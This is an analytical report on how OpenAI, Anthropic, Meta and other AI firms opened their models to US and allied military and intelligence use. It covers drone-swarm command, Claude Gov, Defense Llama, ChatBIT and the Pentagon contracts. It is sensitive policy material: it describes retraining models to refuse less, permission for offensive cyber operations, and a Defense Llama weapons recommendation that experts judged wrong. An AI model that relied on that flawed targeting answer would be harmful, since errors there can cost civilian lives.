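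Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported on 13 February that OpenAI had joined the contest as a partner of two defence technology companies that the Pentagon had selected to compete. In one of the bids, the Applied Intuition proposal, OpenAI's part was the "mission control" element. Two unnamed people told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken orders, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have targeting authority.

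Some Pentagon officials wanted a similar limit. According to The Decoder, several told Bloomberg they were worried about putting generative AI into weapons platforms, and stressed that it should translate commands without controlling what the drones do. The Pentagon's AI strategy from January, however, aimed to deploy AI agents widely across the battlefield.

The limit matters because a model that only translates does not search for targets or choose among them, and the commander remains responsible for the order. The software could also repeat its interpretation in plain words and wait for approval before sending anything to the drones. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said that the human must always clearly understand "what the system is doing and why".

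But translating an order requires interpretation. Donovan wanted commanders to be able to specify desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities. If a commander tells the swarm to destroy the rocket launchers first and keep well away from the village, the model must turn "first" into a ranking and "well away" into a distance. Both 200 metres and two kilometres are defensible readings of "well away", and the choice could determine whether civilians die. So a model without targeting authority can still affect targeting, especially if the commander is too busy to check its work.

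OpenAI could defend its air-defence work with Anduril by saying that the targets were unmanned and the aim was to protect troops, but the swarm contest was not limited in either way. Michael Dodd, a senior DIU official, said at the launch that the software would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness" of the military's autonomous systems. Because the system as a whole could be used to kill people, any defence of OpenAI's participation had to rest on how small the model's task was. Such a defence relies on a distinction close to the one between weapons and command systems that Lucy Suchman had criticised in January 2024.

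It is also unclear whether OpenAI could enforce the limit. According to a summary of Bloomberg's report published by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, OpenAI made no bid of its own and supplied only open-source versions of its models. If so, OpenAI would have no technical way to confine the models to translation, and the arrangement would lack the cloud deployment and company-run safety controls that OpenAI emphasised in its own Pentagon agreement soon afterwards.

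### The other companies that bid

At least three other frontier AI companies sought a part in the contest. Google got through the first selection and then withdrew. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that the company notified the government on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting its proposal for software to command drone swarms. Records seen by Bloomberg show that an internal ethics review came before the decision, which suggests but does not prove that ethical concerns played a part.

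xAI entered together with SpaceX, its parent company, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its questions. Elon Musk, who controls both, had earlier been among those arguing against making "new tools for killing people". The Decoder contrasted OpenAI's narrow role with a wider one for Musk's companies.

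Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported on 2 March that Anthropic had also submitted a proposal, while it was in tense negotiations with the Pentagon over the limits it wanted on military use of its models, including its ban on lethal autonomous warfare. The bid did not necessarily contradict that ban. A person would still give the swarm its orders, and whether the result counted as autonomous warfare would depend on how many decisions were then left to the drones.

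## Anthropic: from intelligence analysis to models built for classified work

In June 2024, nineteen months before the drone-swarm contest opened, Anthropic described a much smaller role for its models in national security. It announced that US government customers could get Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet through Amazon's cloud. Its examples were mostly civilian, such as reviewing documents, improving services for citizens and, before long, helping to coordinate disaster response. It also announced contractual exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis.

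### The June 2024 exceptions

Anthropic named three uses under the exceptions: combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity. It argued that early warning would open "a window for diplomacy" to prevent or deter such activity. All three uses are protective, but they are only examples of foreign intelligence analysis, which includes almost anything a government wants to know about people abroad.

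An agency needed an exception even for the mildest of these uses. Anthropic's general policy, effective 6 June 2024, prohibited tracking a person's location or communications without consent. This rule protected ordinary people from stalkers, but it would also have barred an analyst from using Claude to track human traffickers through intercepted messages.

Anthropic kept its other restrictions, including those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. Under the general policy, customers could not produce or modify weapons, facilitate violence against people or property, identify content for a government to censor, or break into computer systems. These limits were substantial for an intelligence agency, which may run influence campaigns and hack foreign networks as well as read reports. In effect, Anthropic was offering to help agencies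 understand intelligence but not carry out covert action.

### The limit to lower-risk models

Anthropic added that "at present" the exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2. These levels come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. Level 3 is for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had released no Level 3 model by June 2024, so the limit excluded nothing it was then selling, but later models at Level 3 would not automatically come under the exceptions.

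Anthropic released the first such model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company applied Level 3 because it could not rule out that the model needed the extra safeguards. These included classifiers that block a narrow range of dangerous information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic found that a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, did not come close to the Level 3 threshold. If the wording of June 2024 still applied, an intelligence agency could have used Sonnet 4 under the exceptions but not Opus 4.

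It is not publicly known whether the wording still applied. Anthropic may have lifted the limit, replaced it in individual contracts, or kept its government customers on Level 2 models for a time. The first models it built for national security customers must have been within the limit, because the Pentagon was using them by March 2025, two months before Anthropic released anything at Level 3. The evidence about later models is ambiguous. The monitor on those models cannot block a request, which would suit a Level 2 model. But Anthropic's Level 3 rules also allow it to exempt vetted customers from some of the blocking if their use is still monitored, and Anthropic would find it hard to do that monitoring itself on a network where it cannot see the prompts.

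Anthropic could have made a reasonable public case for lifting the limit when Opus 4 came out. The Level 3 safeguards against misuse mainly concern amateurs who want to make weapons of mass destruction, and a defence agency with cleared staff is not that kind of threat. Without an explanation, an outsider reading the 2024 announcement cannot tell whether one of its stated limits still applies.

### Claude inside Palantir's platform

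On 7 November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon's cloud division announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's AI Platform. Anthropic and Palantir said the models had become available there earlier that month. The models ran in a Palantir environment approved for secret data at Impact Level 6. Amazon supplied the cloud and SageMaker, its managed service for running models.

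Suppose an analyst using such a platform wants to know which of 4,000 cargo ships have recently changed their names and then called at a particular port. The platform finds the shipping records the analyst is cleared to see and sends the relevant ones to Claude with the question, so the analyst does not normally open a separate chatbot and paste in documents. The platform can display Claude's answer beside a map or pass it to another program.

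The companies promised faster processing of complex data, better detection of patterns and easier document review. They also said Claude would help officials make better-informed decisions in "time-sensitive situations while preserving their decision-making authorities". The companies thus committed to leaving decisions with officials, but they did not limit what those decisions could concern, which could include whether to approve an air strike within ten minutes.

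Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, compared the offer with work for an American insurer. The insurer had used 78 AI agents, built with Palantir's platform and Claude, to automate much of its underwriting, the process of deciding whom to insure and at what price. Work that once took two weeks could now take three hours. Sankar said Palantir was bringing the "same asymmetric AI advantage" to the US government and its allies. The comparison does not fit well with the promise about officials' authority, because the insurer gained its speed by automating much of a decision-making process. It was a sales comparison, however, and did not describe any military project.

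The companies called the arrangement responsible but did not mention the restrictions Anthropic had kept in June. Futurism did cite the June terms, and said they "conveniently" made room for military and intelligence customers.

Anthropic could see very little of what followed, though it did receive some information before a model went into use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare the answers with earlier results and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. Government customers also gave Anthropic positive feedback on Claude's performance. Through these channels Anthropic could learn, for example, that a model translated a certain dialect badly without learning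 why the military wanted the translations.

Security clearances did not close this gap. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which allowed the company to support classified projects. But a clearance only makes a company eligible to receive secrets, and does not entitle its staff to read whatever an analyst types on a classified network.

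Anthropic had to ask others if it wanted to know about a particular use of its model. *The Cost of Conscience*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites an Axios report that Anthropic contacted Palantir to raise concerns about Claude's part in a secret military operation. Anthropic disputed this, saying the two companies had discussed only certain questions about its usage policy. What they discussed remains unconfirmed. On either account, Anthropic's source of information was Palantir, the contractor that had supplied the model to the military and had a commercial interest in keeping that customer satisfied.

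### Claude Gov

Anthropic announced Claude Gov, its models for national security customers, in early June 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases AI models exclusive to US national security customers* (2025) reported that agencies at the highest level of national security were already using them and that only people working in classified environments had access. The Pentagon had begun using the models in March through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, according to an earlier ruling in the company's suit against the Pentagon, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Claude Gov could analyse documents marked top secret, one level above the data that Palantir's environment was approved to handle in November 2024.

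Under its 2024 arrangement with Palantir, Anthropic supplied its general Claude models to a secure network. For Claude Gov, it changed the models themselves. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) lists four improvements: the models refuse less when working with classified information, understand intelligence and defence documents better, are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpret complex cybersecurity data better. According to Nextgov's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025), Thiyagu Ramasamy, who leads Anthropic's public-sector business, told the press that the company had used "real-world feedback" from its national security customers.

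Models built for classified work refuse less because the caution that suits public use would make them useless there. Developers train commercial models to be wary of requests that look harmful or illegal. A member of the public who pastes in a document stamped "top secret" may well have obtained it from a leak, so it is sensible for the model to decline to summarise it. On a classified network, almost every document carries such a stamp.

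Anthropic later described the change more broadly in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its suit in March. The company wrote that Claude Gov was less likely to refuse requests that would be prohibited for civilians, such as handling classified documents, military operations and threat analysis. The June 2025 description of refusals did not include military operations. Anthropic may have loosened the models further by then, or it may have described them more fully in court because it wanted to show how far it had accommodated the military. Either way, when a model refuses less, the remaining restrictions depend more on the contract.

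The stated purposes widened too. Anthropic said customers might use its systems for work ranging from "strategic planning and operational support" to intelligence analysis and threat assessment. The uses it named in June 2024 were all ways of finding out what other people were doing or planning, whereas strategic planning concerns what the United States itself will do. Operational support is vaguer and can mean arranging cargo flights for an exercise or helping a headquarters plan a raid.

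Anthropic did not explain in the announcement which kinds of operational support it meant, or whether the general policy's ban on battlefield management still applied. It said that Claude Gov had undergone the same rigorous safety testing as its other models. That is useful evidence about the models' behaviour, but the company had defined the permitted work separately, in a government addendum to its usage policy that removed some of the civilian restrictions. The month after the announcement, the Pentagon gave Anthropic its first direct agreement.

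### The four extensions reported in October 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* announced more detailed rules on hacking, including a new section on prohibited attacks against computers and networks. The company still supported work that strengthens security, such as looking for weaknesses with the system owner's consent. A military hacking operation does not have that consent, so any permission for one would have to come from a government contract.

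In October, Axios' *Scoop* reported that Anthropic was planning to grant that permission and three others. The report relied on one unnamed source, and Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment. The source said the company had spent months considering how to adjust its policies as AI models became more capable and reliable.

The first extension would let customers such as the Pentagon conduct cyber operations with Claude Gov, provided that a human was "in the loop". Until then, the source said, they had used Claude only for tasks like analysing cyber threats. Analysing a threat means working out who broke into a network and how, while an operation may involve breaking into someone else's network. The condition could mean that an operator approves each command, or that an operator approves a plan which Claude then carries out in several hundred steps. The second leaves much more to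 the model, and Axios did not report which Anthropic had in mind.

Under another extension, Claude could make recommendations about foreign intelligence as well as analyse it. If several reports described trucks gathering at a depot, for example, it might conclude that an army was preparing to move, then recommend watching the depot, attacking it or warning an ally. A person would still choose, but the model would have influenced which options they considered first.

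Customers would also be able to generate military content, such as war-gaming scenarios and training materials for officers. This is probably the mildest of the four, although a war game can also rehearse a real plan. Finally, Anthropic would provide "sandbox" environments, separate from live work, where customers could explore possible future uses, a practice it had previously restricted.

Anthropic objected to some military uses partly because nobody had tested Claude for them, and the sandboxes, though vaguely defined, are a sensible place to find out whether it makes dangerous mistakes. They also help the customer argue for lifting restrictions, since an officer who has seen Claude perform a prohibited task well for three months will naturally ask why the contract still prohibits it.

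### What the court filings confirm

Court filings confirm at least part of the first extension. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 the usage policy for Pentagon work permitted offensive cyber operations. If Axios' source was right about the earlier rules, Anthropic made this change between October and January. In June 2024 it had said that its restriction on malicious cyber operations would remain. Its general policy at the time also prohibited unauthorised access to computer systems whatever the motive, which matters because one could argue that a lawful government operation is not malicious. The court did not mention a requirement for a human in the loop, but its short description of the policy may have omitted one.

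By then the policy also permitted "certain intelligence collection", which was not on Axios' list. Collection means obtaining information, for example by intercepting messages. The June 2024 exceptions, as Anthropic described them, covered only analysis, which uses information an agency already has.

It is less clear what happened to the other three extensions. The court did not mention recommendations, military content or sandboxes when it described the policy, but it was only giving examples of permitted activities. There is one indirect sign about war games in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, where Anthropic's chief executive described "modeling and simulation" as one of the military's existing uses of Claude (Amodei, 2026). He could have meant war games, though engineers also simulate aircraft and weapons physicists simulate explosions.

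The filings also suggest a possible cause for the changes other than the one Axios' source gave. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing whether to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Later that year, according to Anthropic, the Pentagon extended the demand to every present and future deployment of Claude. More reliable models may well have made Anthropic comfortable with new uses, but its largest potential customer was also pressing it to allow them. The order of events that autumn is not known precisely enough to separate the two causes.

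During negotiations, Anthropic offered to give up most of its restrictions but refused to drop two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The offer shows how far the company was willing to move from the position it had announced in June 2024, but it does not establish that terms allowing the military to do everything else were in force by the end of 2025.

The two remaining exclusions look like what was left of much broader rules. Neither was listed separately in the general policy of June 2024, but its bans on making weapons, facilitating violence and tracking people without consent covered most of the same uses. As Anthropic relaxed those broad rules for the military, it had to state separately the parts it wanted to keep.

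### Whether the company should write its own exceptions

Anthropic's main argument for doing this work is that democracies need the technology. Amodei called this "existentially important" for protecting countries such as the United States and beating their autocratic rivals. When it announced its Pentagon agreement in July 2025, Anthropic argued that democracies should maintain their technological lead to protect against authoritarian misuse. If hostile governments use AI to read intercepted messages and plan attacks, a democracy that refuses to do the same will be slower to notice an attack coming. OpenAI had made much the same argument at Davos, but Anthropic combined it with a list of uses it would not permit.

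The exceptions also compare well with OpenAI's unannounced deletion of its military ban in early 2024. Anthropic kept its general bans, announced that certain agencies would have different terms, and named some of the uses. In the summer of 2024, the public could learn more about the military work Anthropic had approved than about what OpenAI would accept. A vague rule can also expand through interpretation without anyone deciding to change it, which is much harder with a written exception.

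There is some evidence that Anthropic refused government customers rather than granting an exception to every agency that asked. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* relays a Semafor report that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by the company's limits on surveillance and that its refusal had angered the Trump administration.

Critics can reply that the public has never been able to read the exceptions themselves. Even Anthropic's June 2024 announcement called them "a set" and introduced them with "for example", so it did not rule out others. Anthropic promised to evaluate its partnerships and their effects regularly, but it did not promise to publish the findings. The later changes were even harder to follow. An unnamed source revealed the October plans, and the clearest account of the terms in January comes from a lawsuit that Anthropic had not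 expected to bring.

Under the general policy, Anthropic also judges whether the safeguards for a government customer are adequate. The policy provides for no outside review of that judgment, and Anthropic will profit from the sale. The customer must also agree to the terms, but an agency that wants more freedom to use a model is unlikely to stop Anthropic from granting too much.

Secrecy is partly defensible, because a detailed exception might reveal which foreign networks an agency wants to enter or what kind of messages it can intercept. But Anthropic could have announced that it now permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection without naming targets or methods. It had published a list at that level of detail in June 2024, and there are no known complaints that the list endangered an intelligence operation.

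## Meta opens Llama to military users

Meta, like Anthropic, kept its general ban and made an exception for the military. On 4 November 2024, three days before Anthropic and Palantir announced their arrangement, Meta said it was making its Llama models available to US defence and intelligence agencies and their contractors. Llama is a family of open-weight models, so these customers could already download the files like anyone else, but they had lacked Meta's permission to use them for military purposes.

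The licence for Llama 3.2, for example, requires users to follow an acceptable use policy that Meta publishes separately. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids using the model for activities that risk death or bodily harm, and its first examples are "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". The same line covers anything subject to US export rules for weapons. After the announcement, Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* still contained the clause in 2025, and the Llama 3 version was still on Meta's website in August 2026.

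Like OpenAI's old rule, the clause could be read as allowing harmless work for an army, such as summarising aircraft manuals. But under any reading it prohibited planning military operations, which was one of the uses Meta announced.

### The exception and the uses Meta named

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made the announcement in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024). He named 14 companies that would bring Llama to the government, including Amazon, Anduril, Lockheed Martin, Microsoft, Palantir and Scale AI. He did not mention the clause. In its answers to developers' questions, Meta tells government agencies and their partners to write to the company if they are considering a use that the policy prohibits.

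Meta owns Llama and can license it to one customer on terms it denies to others, so Startup Daily went too far in writing that the decision appeared to contravene Meta's own policy. But someone who reads only the policy would conclude that Lockheed Martin may not use Llama for military work, and the announcement does not make clear which of the policy's other bans still apply to the company.

Many of the uses Clegg named were mild. Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents, so that technicians could diagnose faults faster and return aircraft to service. Clegg wrote that language models in general could streamline logistics, track terrorist financing and strengthen cyber defences. Lockheed Martin (2024) described using Llama to write code, analyse data and improve business processes, partly through a tool that runs on the company's own premises. Clegg also mentioned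 civilian projects on safe water, electricity and translation.

Clegg also wrote that Scale AI was adapting Llama for missions such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". OpenAI had begun with cybersecurity and suicide prevention, and Anthropic with warning and analysis, but Meta's stated purposes included combat planning from the start. A later report of such planning would therefore not show that Meta had departed from its original announcement.

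Clegg named no military use that Meta would refuse, and wrote that countries using AI for national security were responsible for doing so ethically and lawfully. This position is coherent for a company that can't see how anyone uses its model, but it gives the public no limit to hold Meta to. Anthropic, by contrast, had at least listed the restrictions it was keeping.

### The Chinese adaptation

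Three days before the announcement, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army were building on Llama. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of which were under the army's Academy of Military Science. The researchers had used Llama to build ChatBIT, a model for gathering and processing intelligence and answering questions for military decision-makers. They hoped to explore using it later for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

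ChatBIT started from a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Reuters called the model Llama 2 but dated its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. Either version was small and fairly old by November 2024. The researchers trained the model further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* explains low-rank adaptation, a technique that has become important in such work. Developers add small matrices to the model's existing layers and train only those, which takes far less computation than retraining the whole model.

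The researchers found that ChatBIT scored higher than Vicuna-13B, another model derived from Llama, on two standard measures, BLEU and ROUGE. ChatBIT described the US Army Research Laboratory's work accurately, for instance, while Vicuna got it wrong. But BLEU and ROUGE mainly count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference text. A model trained on military dialogues will phrase its answers more like military reference texts, so its higher scores do not show that an officer could rely on its advice. The researchers did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

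Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair, because developers need trillions of tokens to build a model from scratch, while the Chinese researchers were adjusting an existing one. Still, 100,000 dialogues could teach a model vocabulary and a style of answering without making it much better at reasoning.

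Researchers at the Chinese state aircraft maker AVIC tried a more ambitious military use of Llama than ChatBIT's. They had Llama 2 choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second program adjusted the tactics in real time. According to the Jamestown Foundation, this raised the jamming strategy's score in simulation by 25 to 31 percent, though nobody tested it outside a simulation.

Meta opened Llama to US military users soon after telling Reuters that any use of its models by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised and broke its policy, but there are good reasons to doubt that one event caused the other. Meta would have needed more than a weekend to get fourteen companies to agree to appear in its announcement, and Scale AI had its adapted Llama ready on the same day. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils 'Defense Llama' large language model for national security users* (2024) reported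 that Scale had worked on it over the previous year and that some military users already had access. The White House had also just told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster.

Meta also had commercial and political reasons. *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) placed the move within the company's campaign for open models. Critics warned that open models would help China, and Clegg replied that the world would probably adopt some open standard anyway and that it should be an American one. The Reuters report made this argument more urgent and may have affected the date or wording of the announcement, but Meta had very probably made the decision before the report appeared.

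Scale's engineers were preparing Llama for combat planning while Meta's public policy prohibited military use and nobody had announced an exception. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) describes the product as a collaboration with Meta, so Meta had probably given permission privately. If so, Meta allowed military use of Llama before it said so publicly.

### Whom the licence restrains

A licence restrains people who have something to lose by breaking it. Lockheed Martin would be reckless to build a product on a model whose licence forbids the work, because Meta could pursue its assets in an American court. A laboratory under the Academy of Military Science has little to fear from Meta's lawyers, and it doesn't need Meta's help because it already has the model files. The Jamestown Foundation called the licence's restrictions "paper tigers".

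Before November 2024, then, Meta's ban on military use mostly restricted the armies and contractors that Meta had the least reason to refuse. This is a strong argument for the exception, since lifting the ban for American users gave China nothing new and keeping it would not have stopped Chinese researchers from using Llama.

The argument does not settle whether Meta should publish the files at all. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can block accounts from China, at least until someone gets around the block. William Hannas of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubted that anything would keep China out, because its best scientists work so closely with American ones. He may be right about AI in general, but a developer can still decide whether to make its newest model available to all militaries at once.

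Meta can restrain American users more easily, because a contractor that used Llama in ways Meta hadn't permitted would risk a lawsuit. But Meta would have to learn of the breach from someone else.

### Defense Llama

Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies and had long worked for the Pentagon, adapted Llama 3 because ordinary models kept refusing to answer military questions. Dan Tadross, its head of federal delivery and a Marine Corps reservist, told DefenseScoop that an officer running an exercise might ask a model for a plan, be told to seek a diplomatic solution, and "slam the laptop closed."

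The engineers first used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example questions with good answers. The training data included military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policies on armed conflict and AI ethics. To change the model's tone, they also used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people reviewed its responses and supplied ones they preferred, based on the intelligence community's style guides. Scale offered the finished model only inside Donovan, its platform for controlled government systems.

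In a demonstration, Tadross asked Defense Llama and another commercial model what tactics Iran had used against coalition forces. The other model refused to answer, while Defense Llama wrote several paragraphs on missiles, cyber warfare, terrorist groups and naval forces. The refusal seems to have protected no one, since an analyst could find the same material in a library, and the example is a fair argument for adapting models to military users.

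Scale went well beyond background research in its advertising, suggesting the model for planning military and intelligence operations and saying customers could build it into command and control platforms and decision-support systems. Scale AI's later page *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense* lists "Target Analysis" among the uses, although the example under that heading is about how an enemy might attack an American base and how to counter it. Tadross expected that fewer people at headquarters would be able to use more data and decide faster. Meta's chief strategy officer, David Wehner, endorsed the product in Scale's announcement.

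In an example on Scale's website, an imaginary user asked Defense Llama which JDAMs an F-35B fighter could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while minimising collateral damage. A JDAM is a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. Defense Llama suggested three bombs weighing from 500 to 2,000 pounds.

The Intercept (2024) showed this to munitions and targeting experts, who judged it useless. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb disposal technician, found factual errors, including a reference to a 500-pound penetrating bomb that does not exist in the US arsenal. Ball also pointed out that the user had ruled out the weapons normally chosen to limit collateral damage by insisting on a JDAM and on destroying the building. A competent adviser would have challenged the question, or at least asked about the building and what was next to it.

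N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs Armament Research Services, thought the answer would be more dangerous for a user without specialist knowledge, who would be less likely to notice the mistakes. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said that no American targeting cell was using such a model to choose weapons and that anyone who proposed it would be "laughed out of the room". Bryant knew how these teams work but had left the service, so his account is an informed opinion about late 2024 and may not hold for later years.

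Scale replied that the picture was only meant to show that an adapted model can respond to military questions, and that it was ridiculous to treat a hypothetical website example as real output. It then captioned the picture "for demo purposes only". Meta declined to comment.

Scale's reply is partly fair, because one marketing image is poor evidence about a product. In the live demonstration, Tadross had asked a similar question about a hardened structure near a civilian facility, and Defense Llama's answer mentioned the distance to the facility, the hardness of the target and the time available. That answer was better than the one on the website. But Scale had promised accuracy, and it chose the website example for its advertising. Scale also did not answer when The Intercept asked whether Pentagon customers were using the model in the way the advertisement showed.

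### Allied governments

Meta soon gave similar permission to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group. Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* reported this in November 2024, citing Bloomberg. In September 2025 Meta added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. The Sun Malaysia noted that the US government had approved Llama for federal agencies the day before this expansion.

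Kaplan (2025), in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, explained that Llama appealed to these governments because they could train it on their own secret data, run it on classified systems and put versions on devices in the field without sending anything to an outside AI company. For a European ministry worried about depending on an American supplier, this is an advantage over a model that runs only in the developer's cloud.

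Meta said it would consider more countries in consultation with the US government. Kaplan, like Clegg, left the countries using the model responsible for acting ethically and lawfully. The extension allowed more armies to use Llama, but the purposes Meta named, such as better decisions and "mission-specific capabilities", were if anything vaguer than those it gave in 2024.

### Headsets for soldiers

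With Llama, Meta supplied a general model and left others to make military products from it. In May 2025, Meta agreed to help design military hardware itself, working with Anduril, OpenAI's partner in drone defence, on helmets and headsets for American soldiers. Anduril's co-founder Palmer Luckey had co-founded Oculus, the headset company that Meta bought in 2014.

Meta and Anduril aimed to give soldiers better perception and "intuitive control of autonomous platforms on the battlefield", according to Bloomberg's *Meta Teams Up With Anduril to Make AI-Powered Military Products* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the first products, called EagleEye, would have equipment to control drones and thermal sensors to help detect enemies. The headset would also show information from Anduril's Lattice software, according to a press release reprinted in ASDNews' *Anduril and Meta Team Up to Transform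 XR* (2025).

A display like this can keep a soldier alive by marking friendly troops in the dark or warning of an approaching drone. But finding enemies is part of targeting, and the designers also want the system to suggest how to respond to them. *Inside Anduril and Meta's quest to make smart glasses for warfare*, a 2026 article, gives the example of a soldier who sends a drone to search an area for artillery. The system then recommends a response, perhaps a strike by another drone nearby. The strike would still need approval through the normal chain of command. The soldier might direct all this with eye movements and light taps.

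Meta's part may be narrower. Jackson (2025), in *Meta Reunites With Fired Oculus Founder Palmer Luckey*, wrote that EagleEye would combine Llama with Lattice. Anduril executive Quay Barnett, describing the equipment to reporters in August 2026, credited Meta only with work on the display glasses, which Anduril had developed with Meta and the eyewear brand Oakley. Anduril built the night-vision sensor bar itself. Barnett also said that frontier models worn on the body could do much more than the Army had originally asked for, but did not name a model.

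The headset is still a prototype. DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026) reported that Army Rangers had tested the first version in field-like conditions that summer. Anduril was dissatisfied with its night-vision arrangement and redesigned it. The company plans to deliver 170 prototypes of the second version, with tests starting in early 2027, and the Army could choose a product to buy in fiscal year 2028. Rivet and Elbit Systems of America are also competing.

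### Known use, and the models of 2026

Few military uses of Llama are documented, and most are mild. Kaplan described a pilot project with the Army's Combined Arms Support Command to speed up routine repairs, which fits the maintenance work in the first announcement. Tadross said that people in combatant commands and other military groups could use Defense Llama on certain networks, but would not name the units or the networks. Combat planning is an announced and permitted use of Llama, and some of the people who do such planning had the tool, but no public account describes an operation they planned with it.

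Scale's business with the Pentagon has grown. Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reported a contract for sifting data and assisting decisions, five times the size of one from September 2025. The report does not specify how much of the work relies on Llama, but Meta now has a financial interest in the work whether or not it uses Llama. AI Tool Briefing's *Meta's Muse Spark Drops* cites a CNBC report that Meta paid $14.3 billion in June 2025 for a nonvoting 49% stake in Scale, in a deal that also made Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer.

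Under Wang, Meta no longer released all its leading models openly. It launched Muse Spark in April 2026 as a closed model, which *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (Ars Technica, 2026) called a clean break from Llama. In October it published the files of a version called Muse Spark Open but kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Wang cited security and performance as reasons. If Meta sold a closed model to the military, it could negotiate to run the model itself and monitor its use, as OpenAI says it does.

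*Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) lists the companies that had signed agreements for classified networks by May 2026, and Meta is not among them. Llama could still be on those networks, because Amazon and Microsoft are on the list and both had offered Llama to government customers through their secure clouds since 2024. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon wanted both open and closed models so that it would not depend on a single supplier.

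Muse Spark Open would suit that purpose. It has 816 billion parameters, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says it can run on two linked desktop computers. Those are far too large for a soldier's headset but would fit easily in a field headquarters. Meta released the model under a new licence, and the announcement does not say whether the exception for military users of Llama carries over. Meta said it had given the model extra safety training because the files would be public. Scale trained Llama 3 to refuse less, and a contractor with permission could try the same with Muse Spark Open.

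## The 2025 Pentagon contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI

By the start of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all changed their rules or made exceptions so that the US military could use their models. Google withdrew its public pledge against weapons work in February. xAI had published few restrictions on military use. In June and July, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed prototype agreements with Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

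### Google's pledge and its removal

Google made its pledge after a dispute over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which it had developed AI to analyse drone footage. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the partnership. Dozens resigned the following month. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June Pichai published a set of AI principles.

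In these principles, Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons or other technologies meant or used mainly to injure people or "directly facilitate" their injury. It also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. However, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, Pichai said the company would keep working with the military on noncombat projects, such as veterans' health care and search and rescue.

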